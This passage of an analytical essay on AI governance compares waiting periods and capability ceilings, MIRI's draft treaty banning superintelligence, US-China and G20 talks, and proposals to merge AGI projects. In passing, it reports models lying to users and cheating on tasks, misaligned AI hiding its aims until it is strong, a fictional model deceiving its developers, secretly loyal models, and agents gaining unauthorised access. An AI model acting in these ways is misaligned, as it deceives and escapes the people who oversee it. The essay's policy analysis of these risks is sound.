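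The proposals leave out most of the details. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it or what would happen to a company that did not. Diario TI adds that OpenAI relies on standards agreed among companies and assigns no specific role to government. Amodei, by contrast, wants a qualified agency to set the thresholds and the authorities to have the power to enforce them, but he does not say what the thresholds should be either.

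Amodei prefers capability thresholds to compute caps, which limit the computing power that developers may use. A cap would be easier to check, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can measure a model's abilities. But a cap could stop a large, harmless model while allowing a smaller, dangerous one.

### What each rule leaves open

A speed limit slows development but sets no stopping point. Even if all research stopped during every 90-day wait, the developer in the example would complete eight generations in five years, and the rule would eventually permit the use of each one. If people could not control the sixth, the limit would only postpone its use. The delay is valuable only if people use it to learn something that changes what the developer does next.

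A speed limit requires less measurement than a capability ceiling. Once officials know that a model falls under the rule, they only have to check whether the waiting period has passed. But they must still define "much more capable", because otherwise a developer could produce a series of slightly better models and never have to wait. The agency can also extend the wait, which blurs the distinction between the two rules. If it could do so indefinitely, it would in effect be enforcing a ceiling, and the developer would not know in advance what it had to do to pass.

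A capability ceiling can stop progress at a chosen point, but it requires a scale for measuring capability and a limit on that scale. Nobody has publicly proposed a limit. OpenAI suggests basing the scale on perplexity, alongside other tests, but InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own Pachocki considers the scores hard to compare between laboratories.

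A limit set relative to people is also hard to define. Models already outperform experts at some tasks and fail at others that most people find easy, so it is unclear what "twice as capable" as a person would mean. OpenAI's wish to raise the limit as human capabilities grow is ambiguous too. If "human capabilities" include what people can do with AI, each better model would help raise the limit for the next.

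The rules would also affect competition differently. Under a fixed ceiling, the leader has to stop while its competitors catch up. If every company has to wait the same length of time, the leader can keep most of its lead. Companies therefore have reasons unrelated to safety to favour one rule or the other, depending on their position.

A law could include both a wait and a threshold, as Amodei's outline does. The wait would give evaluators some time with every major new model, even one they had wrongly placed below the threshold. The threshold would allow the authorities to hold back a model after the wait ended.

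### The objection that the rules are too weak

Gould and Bostock's estimate is a serious objection to the waiting period, but it does not cover the other four principles. One of these, the power to block training, could have a much larger effect, depending on where an agency set the thresholds and how readily it used the power.

thezvi doubts that the other principles have enough force. He supports independent audits of risk assessments but asks who would carry them out, and who would decide whether an assessment was good enough. The major companies already test their models before release, so a legal duty to test would change little unless a bad result had consequences. Amodei's answer is to let the authorities block the model. That would be a real sanction, but regulators would still need a standard for "unacceptable risk" that they could defend against a very large company.

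The exemption for safety work is another weak point. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a personal blog post from Tech Trenches, complains that under Anthropic's 14-day rule the company itself decides which research counts as safety work and which as capability work. The boundary is hard to draw even in good faith. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and a better researcher. A legally required wait would need someone outside the company, perhaps the embedded evaluators, to settle such cases.

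Some critics want development to stop altogether. AdamYedidia would prefer that, and supports Patel's version of the wait only as an improvement on Amodei's. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that developers can build it safely. Only the first of these reasons depends on what other countries do. thezvi therefore wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If he would not, his disagreement with those who want a halt is about whether developers can make AI safe while building it, and no agreement with China would resolve it.

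Anthropic's lobbying may not match the essay. Diario TI reports that Charlie Bullock of LawAI accuses the company of lobbying for minimal oversight. It also notes that a draft Anthropic bill, which became public in October, would have overridden state laws. In June Anthropic had said that Congress should override state laws only with a federal law at least as strong as the company's own framework, and only on the safety matters that law covered. A bill that met both conditions would be consistent with the June position but harder to reconcile with the November essay, in which Amodei wants states to remain free to go further in most areas.

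### The objection that the rules protect incumbents

Other critics think the rules would go too far and benefit the wrong companies. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a polemical article, collects several of their complaints. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argues that only companies with many lawyers could cope with such rules, so the leading companies would write them and then shut out newcomers. He also objects that Amodei discusses at length how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could switch it off. After the September essay, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that laboratories should police themselves without needing anyone's permission or a cartel.

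In reply to the first complaint, Amodei says the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. A small company building video tools would not have to assess catastrophic risks or wait 90 days to use a new model. This would spare most start-ups the burden, but it would not help a company about to become a serious competitor. That company would take on all the duties at once, while trying to catch up with companies that had helped design the rules and already had the staff to comply.

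The complaint about a cartel applies more to OpenAI's proposal, since the companies would agree on the standards themselves. OpenAI says it wants many companies to succeed, and that the standards should accommodate different technical approaches and apply consistently. It does not explain what an excluded or aggrieved company could do about the standards. Under Amodei's version, such a company could challenge a public authority, but that authority would have the power that worries Le Pogam. According to Mynavi News, Amodei wants regulators to follow clear procedures when they block a model. How well these procedures would protect companies depends on details his outline leaves to the law, such as who may appeal and how quickly.

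Freedom Bunker also objects that the law would bind only American companies. Amodei would pair the law with export controls on chips and limits on China's remote access to data centres. He estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. On Gould and Bostock's estimate, a 60-day wait would use up between a third and two-thirds of a lead that size if Chinese developers did not slow down too. A longer wait would give safety researchers more time but use up more of the lead.

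## Treaties to prohibit superintelligence and self-improving AI

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that no company or state should build a superintelligence with anything like present methods, and that governments should stop everyone from trying. A waiting period or a rising ceiling helps only if developers can fix each new system's faults before it is too powerful to correct, and Yudkowsky and Soares do not believe they can. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. Two months after the book appeared, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a draft treaty to show how a prohibition might work.

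### The argument and its weak points

The book starts from the premise that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. Developers train a model by running a process that adjusts billions of numbers inside it until its answers score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can reliably tell from those numbers why the model made a choice, or rewrite them to give it a particular goal. The MIRI draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), adds that companies still fail at much easier tasks. Despite developers' efforts, users can trick models into giving forbidden answers, and models cheat on assignments and lie to users.

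*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that the book offers thought experiments and a definition of intelligence that assumes the conclusion. This is a fair complaint about the certainty in the book's title, since faults in today's models do not prove that a superintelligence would kill everyone. But the people who want to build one have no proof that it would be safe either. In a November 2026 letter quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, Britain's AI Security Institute wrote that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

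A more practical objection is that AI could do the alignment research itself. Scher and colleagues answer that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and that systems strong enough to solve it may already be dangerous. Relying on AI for this research would require a stage at which a model is capable enough to help and still safe to use. Nobody knows whether that stage exists or how long it would last.

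The book's next premise is that there would be no second attempt. Engineers usually learn from accidents, but people could not learn from one that left them unable to correct the system. In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Adler writes that on this view alignment may be "one-strike-and-you're-out", and stresses that Yudkowsky and Soares do not think it impossible. They doubt that people will get enough tries, because developers can test only systems too weak to take over, and the results have to hold for a system strong enough to do so.

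This premise is weaker if capability rises in small steps. Each model would then closely resemble the one before, so serious faults would probably appear first in a milder form. The Hugging Face attack, for example, did little damage and prompted OpenAI to rebuild its safeguards. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that a weak system with bad aims has good reason to behave until it is strong, and that nobody can tell in advance which step is the last safe one. Their premise would be more plausible in an intelligence explosion, which would leave less time between steps, so its plausibility partly depends on whether governments slow the explosion.

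The conclusion that no one should be allowed to build a superintelligence also assumes that a prohibition would hold. If only cautious developers obeyed it, the least cautious would build one first. Scher and colleagues accept this, and estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pact between the United States and China without global enforcement might, they estimate, gain a couple of years. They conclude that the ban must cover every country.

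They also argue for the ban without relying on the book's near-certainty of extinction. They write that many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10 per cent, and that no government would accept that risk from a nuclear plant. The lower estimate makes their case easier to defend, but it also gives more weight to the ban's drawbacks. They list several: the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and governments would gain powers that they could abuse. Someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent, or expects the ban to collapse, could reasonably reject it.

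### The MIRI draft, article by article

MIRI published an early version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website because members of Congress had asked for concrete proposals. It came with the warning "We are not policy experts". The November 2025 draft has fifteen articles and presents its numbers as best guesses.

**Purpose and parties (Articles I to III).** The parties promise not to develop superintelligence or do anything that brings it materially closer. The draft defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because the parties could not wait for proof of that ability, they would presume that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. The United States and China form an Executive Council, which other states may later join. The Council acts only by consensus, and either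 member can veto the decisions of the technical body that runs the system day to day. The head of that body may tighten or loosen the limits in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

**Training (Article IV).** The limits count floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that a computer performs during training.

| Computing used | Rule |
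|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run, which may use only listed techniques |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

Developers had already passed this ceiling. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the limit, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. People could keep using these models but could not improve them much. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

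**Chips (Articles V to VII).** Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s into declared facilities that inspectors can visit. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely.

The number 16 follows from the training limits. Scher and colleagues assume that 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ useful operations a second. At that rate, somebody with a small undeclared cluster could train a harmless model of 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days but would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and break the ban. The parties would also track new chips from the factory onwards and stop production wherever they could not track them. They would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the treaty. If inspectors could not establish what a cluster was doing, its operators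 would have to switch it off.

**Research (Articles VIII and IX).** The treaty would also restrict research into better general-purpose training methods, training spread across many small sites, and faster AI chips or new ways to make them. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. Scher and colleagues say research bans are normally a bad idea, but think this one is necessary because the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year. After four years at that rate, a training run at the legal limit would match one that had previously needed 81 times as much computing. Each country would need an agency to explain the rules to researchers and penalise violations.

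Articles X to XII cover violations. A country that suspects a secret project could ask for a challenge inspection, and the suspected country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Council's decision. No country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. Whistleblowers and their families could claim asylum abroad.

The Council must approve each challenge inspection by consensus, so the United States and China, the two countries most able to cheat, could each veto inspections of their own suspected sites. The draft partly compensates by having each run its own intelligence effort against the other, with access to all the technical body's data.

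If a country appears to be building superintelligence, the parties first turn to sanctions and other peaceful measures. If those fail, or there is no time for them, any party may take "Protective Actions", which include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres. That party must publicly explain its actions and stop once the threat is gone, and it may not use them to take territory or overthrow a government. The other parties promise not to retaliate, and the Council reviews the action afterwards. Scher and colleagues cite the American and Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as precedent.

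These actions may also target countries that never joined the treaty and so never promised not to retaliate. An attack on a data centre in a nuclear-armed state could start the sort of war that arms control is meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues reply that states would act this way anyway if they understood the danger, and that written rules make misjudgement less likely. Their argument depends on all sides judging the danger alike, but a government that shared this judgement would have little reason to stay out of the treaty.

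**Changes and withdrawal (Articles XIII to XV).** The technical body tests permitted models to see whether the limits need changing, and the parties review the whole agreement every three years. The agreement has no end date, though the draft envisages states lifting the restrictions once they can develop superintelligence safely. A country may leave with 12 months' notice, but it must first hand over or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment, and it remains subject to Protective Actions. These conditions are meant to stop a country from leaving and keeping its programme, as North Korea did with the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

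The draft argued for stopping before anyone had trained AI that could substantially automate AI research, because after that governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. In August 2025, it described existing models as probably not capable enough for this to matter. METR's later estimate of the speedup at Anthropic makes that much harder to assume. A treaty signed now would leave existing models running on monitored chips, and inspectors would have to work out which of the models' millions of tasks were forbidden research.

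### What the other proposals would ban

Tens of thousands of people have endorsed a much shorter demand, the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. The statement would ban a capability without limiting computing power or restricting research, so people who would disagree about almost every article of the MIRI draft can sign it. But governments could not enforce the ban until someone decided which systems it covered, and by then such a system might already exist.

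The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, proposed banning an activity instead. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on several red lines, including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Of all the proposals, this one most directly targets an intelligence explosion. It would forbid full recursive self-improvement but permit the partial kind that Anthropic and OpenAI practise today, since their staff approve and direct the work. Much would depend on what counts as approval, because a manager who authorises a year of automated research at once keeps far less control than one who approves each experiment.

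In *A Narrow Path* (2024), the campaign group ControlAI proposes that states prevent superintelligence for 20 years. To do this, they would prohibit AI systems that improve other AI systems and systems able to break out of their environment. Developers of powerful models would need a licence. The ban on AI that improves AI could apply even to partial self-improvement, including AI companies' everyday use of coding assistants.

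In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wants to "close the gates" to both superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks. He objects to systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy, but would let developers keep building powerful tools that lack one of the three. Because this combination is hard to measure in advance, he would enforce the ban by capping the computing power used to train and run a system.

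The MIRI draft combines the approaches. It aims to prevent a capability by banning the use of compute above a limit and banning a field of research. It has no separate rule on AI that improves AI, because the research ban applies whether a person or a model does the work. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but say that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. People also dispute whether a compute limit could hold back an intelligence explosion driven by better software.

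### What governments are negotiating

No government has proposed any of these bans. The closest thing to a negotiation began with Chinese President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, when the two governments agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The American text announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese text calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

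The American name is misleading. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for the whole technology, so the talks are not specifically about AI beyond human ability. China's foreign ministry said only that it respects the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

Experts who spoke to the broadcaster Voice of America expected little beyond a system for reporting incidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that one trigger for a report might be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the summit's results may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

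On 11 November, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had described the dialogue as established and expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He did not mention limits on development.

Scher and colleagues outline a six-stage path to their treaty, and the talks are only at the beginning. The second stage includes secure communication channels, along with advance notice of large training runs, which neither government has promised. Negotiations on a ban come in the third stage. A serious incident report might still persuade leaders to go further, and the two governments would already have officials who talk to each other.

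Britain wants a wider agreement. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the world was at a tipping point and that recursive self-improvement without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". He hopes that the G20 group of the world's largest economies will sign a "Manchester compact" at the summit Britain will host on 27 and 28 November 2027.

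IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists Burnham's four proposed safeguards: people must be able to intervene in AI systems, developers must disclose risks and incidents, independent experts must be able to assess how companies manage the risks, and the public must benefit. The AI Security Institute is to propose technical standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Al Bayan's *العالم أمام نقطة تحول.. بريطانيا تسعى لكبح تطور الذكاء الاصطناعي* notes that the plan does not aim to halt AI development and is so far only a British proposal. The plan is closer to Amodei's call for outside evaluators than to a prohibition.

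The G20 includes both the United States and China, and has a record of agreeing on AI. *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* (Turobov, 2025) reports an analysis of 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024, which found no language of race or rivalry in their discussion of AI governance. But the G20's 2019 AI principles are non-binding, and principles are easier to agree on than limits that cost somebody money. AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts Burnham's position with that of Trump, who wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Even if every member signed on schedule, a developer that finished a new generation of AI every four months would complete about three generations before then.

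### Precedents: visible and valuable activities

States have given up dangerous technologies before. How well the bans held depended largely on whether outsiders could see the banned activity and how much states lost by giving it up.

Nuclear weapons are valuable, but the work needed to make them is fairly visible. Enriching uranium takes large plants and materials that inspectors can count, and the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared facilities. The non-proliferation treaty, in force since 1970, has 191 parties. In return for giving up the weapons, countries could still have nuclear power. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired the bomb anyway. Most people still count the treaty a success because there are fewer nuclear states than there might have been, but Scher and colleagues could not accept even one exception to a ban on superintelligence.

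Ease of detection also shaped the bans on nuclear testing. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where tests were hard to detect.

Biological weapons are much easier to hide. A laboratory that makes them can look like one that makes vaccines, and the 1975 convention against them has no inspectors. The United States had already abandoned its programme, so it gave up little by joining. The Soviet Union joined, then secretly ran a very large weapons programme for years. Most countries appear to have kept to the ban because they saw little use for the weapons, and the convention had no good way of catching those that broke it.

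Human cloning is also hard to detect, since a small clinic could attempt it. The United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration against it in 2005, though many countries have banned reproductive cloning in their own laws, and nobody has credibly shown that a cloned child exists. But cloned babies give a country no military or economic advantage, and the procedure would be dangerous for the child, so this restraint is weak evidence that states would give up something they badly want.

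Large training runs resemble uranium enrichment in that they need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find, and those with 10,000 probably are too, but that clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Research on better training methods is more like biological weapons research, because a few people with ordinary computers might do it unnoticed. A prohibition would have to cover both, and the secret discovery of a better training method could make limits on large training runs easier to evade.

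Advanced AI is also more valuable than anything these treaties prohibited. Governments want it for defence, companies sell it to the public, and investors paid a record sum for shares in Anthropic. Nuclear power could be separated from nuclear weapons well enough to offer countries the first in return for giving up the second. The MIRI draft offers a similar bargain, access to existing AI in return for giving up better models, but companies and their customers are waiting for those better models.

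Yudkowsky and Soares see superintelligence as a weapon that kills whoever builds it. If leaders came to share that view, they would gain nothing by cheating, and the ban would be easier to keep than any earlier ban. Scher and colleagues concede that the United States and China were not worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt. They also write that even under a treaty, leaders might one day have to weigh the risk that a secret project succeeds against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

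## Stopping to assist, or merging behind, one leading project

The leading developer can slow down only until its nearest competitor catches up. Some proposals would address this by removing competitors, rather than restraining them with speed limits or treaties. Trailing developers would stop and help the leader, or a government would combine several developers into one project. The remaining project could then spend time on safety without being overtaken by a less careful developer.

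### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

OpenAI was still a young nonprofit when it adopted its Charter, which the blogger Willison (2026) dates to April 2018. If "a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before we do", the Charter commits OpenAI to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". In it, OpenAI warns that late-stage AGI development could become a race with no time for adequate precautions. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that are better than people at most economically valuable work.

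The Charter does not define "value-aligned". Presumably the project would have to share OpenAI's stated aim of benefiting everyone without concentrating power unduly. The "safety-conscious" requirement is easy to meet if good intentions are enough, but very hard if the project must show that its system is safe. The Charter gives no outsider a say in judging either requirement, so OpenAI would decide whether a competitor qualified for its help.

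OpenAI is more specific about "close", writing that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Applying this test requires a forecast, and forecasters disagree widely about AGI. Suppose OpenAI gives a competitor a 60 per cent chance of success within two years and itself 65 per cent. The competitor passes the threshold, but OpenAI can say that it expects to succeed first and so has no obligation to assist. In a close race, where the promise would matter most, two companies could both sincerely believe they were ahead.

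OpenAI left the remaining terms to "case-by-case agreements" and did not explain why. In 2018 it could not have known whether the other project would be a company, a university or a state, or whether it would need chips, staff or money. The other project would also have to accept the help and trust OpenAI with its secrets. Leaving the terms open means the parties would have to negotiate them when OpenAI expected time to be short. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later said the Charter's clause was about helping other organisations "to advance safety" instead of racing with them. On that reading, OpenAI would still have to stop racing but might offer only its safety research.

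It is unclear whether the clause still applies. *Our principles* (Altman, April 2026) does not mention stopping to assist anyone. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before it proceeds. That could include a joint pause, but OpenAI would keep its own project. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, concludes that the company would no longer step aside. She also quotes Altman's view that AGI has a "ring of power" quality, and that the solution is to share the technology widely so that nobody has the ring. Someone who believes this has a non-financial reason to refuse to help a single leader.

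OpenAI's newer statement of its principles leaves out the clause, but Altman did not say that the new principles replaced the Charter. The clause was still on OpenAI's website two months later, on 24 June 2026.

At least one writer has argued that OpenAI should already act on its charter commitment to assist a safety-focused competitor. Feedbagel's *OpenAI's Charter Commitment to Surrender AGI Race to Safety-Focused Competitors* summarises an essay that names Anthropic as the qualifying project because of its safety-focused culture and its method of training models on written principles. These reasons support only the claim that Anthropic is safety-focused. OpenAI would owe its help only if Anthropic were also close to AGI and likely to build it first. OpenAI could also dispute the safety claim by pointing to Anthropic's incidents with uncontrolled agents and its weakened pledge to pause.

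### How a merger lengthens the lead

Suppose the leading American developer is 6 months ahead of another American company and 12 months ahead of a Chinese one. If the leader stops work, the other American company catches up after 6 months, and the leader no longer controls how carefully the most advanced work proceeds. If the two American companies merge, their nearest competitor is the Chinese company, so the merged project can stop for 12 months before anyone catches up.

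The merger has removed only the domestic competitor that would have pressed the leader to resume, and has not slowed the Chinese company.

A merger might also change how fast each side works. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a note from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, explains that pooling chips could speed up the American project, increase its lead and so give it more time to pause later. But China might respond by combining its own developers. The table shows what the lead in the example would be a year after the merger if one or both sides worked 25 per cent faster from then on.

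| Who speeds up after the merger | Lead over the Chinese developer a year later |
|---|---|
| Neither | 12 months |
| Only the merged American project | 15 months |
| Both | About 10 months |
| Only the Chinese developer | About 7 months |

When both speed up equally, the American project stays ahead by the same amount of progress, but the Chinese developer now needs less time to make that progress. In the last case, the merger adds barely a month to the leader's initial 6-month lead. Forethought thinks this is a real possibility, since a merged project could lose its advantage to bureaucracy and reduced innovation while China centralised more efficiently. Politics could also prevent the project from using its lead, because a government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China would find it hard to announce a pause.

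A domestic law requiring the two American companies to stop together could achieve much the same result, since neither could overtake the other and both could wait until the Chinese company caught up. The case for a merger therefore depends on such a law being impossible to pass or too easy to evade. It also depends on how large the leads are. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China, so the example may overstate the leads.

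### Voluntary help and national projects

Voluntary assistance would need no new law or agency, but the companies would have to want it. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the generative AI boom might have come later without the intense rivalry between the two companies. They do cooperate to some extent, but this falls far short of giving up a project to help a competitor's. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had worked together on safety for several weeks.

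Governments could instead force a merger. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) examines an extreme case in which the American government puts all AGI development into one project under its direct control. The government might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept contracts needed for national defence. The report also quotes a 2024 recommendation by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission for a "Manhattan Project-like program" devoted to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission wanted to centralise development to go faster, so a national project will not necessarily slow down just because it has no domestic competitors.

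The United States has not set up such a project. In October 2026 Trump appointed four officials to lead a Super Intelligence Force, but it has no statutory authority (Stan 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

The best-known picture of a forced consolidation is in AI 2027, a fictional scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. An American company called OpenBrain is 3 to 9 months ahead of its competitors. In one of the two endings, it slows down after evidence that its best model is deceiving its developers, then shuts that model down and builds more transparent ones. China's leading company is close behind. According to a passage quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of the five American companies trailing OpenBrain and "sell most of their compute to OpenBrain".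 The extra chips help to make up for the time that OpenBrain spends on safety.

Selling the chips would be quicker than merging six companies, since OpenBrain would not have to combine their management or agree on one research plan. The sale would also leave the power with a single private company. AI 2027 says that it does not recommend what it depicts, and that this ending was harder to write than the other because it had to get from a difficult situation to a good outcome. The scenario illustrates how consolidation could provide more time, but it is not evidence that consolidation would do so.

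### International laboratories

Other proposals would make several governments joint owners of the project. People often suggest CERN, the physics laboratory that European states run together, as a model. A similar AGI laboratory would pool its members' money and researchers. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) points out that people will probably use AGI mainly for commercial purposes, while CERN is a scientific project. CERN also publishes its results, and the members of an AGI laboratory would want to keep its most important results secret.

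The report also offers Intelsat as a model, without claiming that it is clearly better than CERN. The United States and its allies founded Intelsat in 1964 to build a global network of communications satellites. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes, but it needed a further 12.5 per cent from other members for the most important decisions. Contractors developed the satellites. Intelsat reached global coverage within five years and kept a near-monopoly for over a decade. From 1973, new agreements limited the American share of the votes to 40 per cent. Intelsat is a good precedent for sharing control of a valuable technology but a poor one for slowing its development, because its members wanted satellites as soon as possible.

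Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) bases a plan called "Intelsat for AGI" on this history. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. All members would ban frontier training outside the project, which would hire one or more existing companies to develop its models.

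The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes and could settle most matters alone. Major decisions, such as whether to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (at least six countries). To stop the United States from taking over, each founder's leader would have access to kill switches in the data centres. The project would also encrypt each model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and divide them among the founders. Decrypting them would require the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

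Countries that stayed out of the project but agreed not to train frontier models would get cheap access to its AI, a share of its equity and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused to agree to this would lose all AI-related trade. The plan would encourage China to join, though not as a founder.

The project would first accelerate AI. It would fund training runs perhaps 3 or 10 times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt, to get far enough ahead to pause for months at a time during an intelligence explosion. Forethought accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, and thinks the ability to stop and start is worth it. But if the members stopped cooperating after the large runs and before the pauses, AGI would come sooner without the pauses that were meant to justify the acceleration.

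Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes a narrower version that would limit only the most dangerous capabilities, above all the ability to do AI research, while promoting helpful ones such as forecasting. This would target the feedback loop more directly and might make companies less hostile. Forethought is unsure whether it is technically feasible, because developers would have to separate abilities that tend to improve together.

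### Concentrated power and lost criticism

The main argument against all these mergers is that one project would hold too much power. Forethought expects a single western project to have more resources than any company has now and closer ties to the American government. Without competitors, it would also have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI. At worst, a small group could use the project to seize permanent control. For example, it might train models to be secretly loyal to particular people, which would be easier to hide if few outsiders had the expertise to detect it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that the first project to build AGI becomes a de facto world government after a large enough intelligence explosion.

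Careful design could limit this power. Many companies could adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, and the law could forbid the project from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. Forethought doubts that such rules would be enough, because a project that became very powerful could ignore them, and it is harder to get rid of a competitor than to change a policy.

Supporters of a merger sometimes reply that power will concentrate anyway if self-improving AI lets the leader pull far ahead, so governments should set up a well-designed monopoly early. Forethought disagrees that such concentration is inevitable. It suggests limiting the lead by requiring the leader to sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. But the leader would then have less of a lead to use for safety, so governments would have to choose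 how much of that safety margin to give up to keep power dispersed.

A merger would also remove some of the project's best-informed critics. Competitors can find faults in one another's systems and have a reason to publicise them. They may also publish safety research to look more responsible. Amodei's "Race to the Top" depends on competition, since job candidates cannot reward the safer company if there is only one. Independent evaluators such as METR could still inspect a merged project, but they would rely on it for access and have no other western developer to compare it with.

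### Security, China and competition law

A single project could also be a single point of failure, because if its alignment method were faulty, no other Western developer would be trying a different one. The counterargument is that each additional project gives someone another chance to build a dangerous system, so several projects are safer only if they catch one another's mistakes in time.

A similar disagreement arises over theft. A merged project would have fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them, but spies would try harder to get in. Forethought expects the extra protection to work better against small groups than against China, which has the resources for a serious attack and would have a stronger motive.

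Forethought mentions that China might go beyond espionage or a merger of its own and blockade Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. The Intelsat plan is meant to reduce this danger by offering China benefits and leaving Taiwan out of the founding group. Even so, an American-led monopoly would be threatening to cut off AI-related trade if China kept training frontier models, and its leaders might reasonably see that as an ultimatum.

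Competition law is another obstacle. American law forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition, as a merger of all the leading developers probably would. Companies can face legal trouble even if they stay separate. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports on a consumer suit over an alleged agreement to slow AI. Congress could exempt a merger, or the government could run the project itself, but either solution would remove a legal protection against concentrated power.

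Forethought's 2024 note tentatively concludes that merging western AI projects into one would probably do more harm than good, but cautions against confidence either way. It argues that a merger probably wouldn't greatly reduce the risk of AI taking over, because China would speed up and regulation could restrain several separate western companies fairly well. Its contributors put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent. Someone who thinks that risk is much higher could accept a greater danger of dictatorship in return for more time, provided the merged project would use that time.

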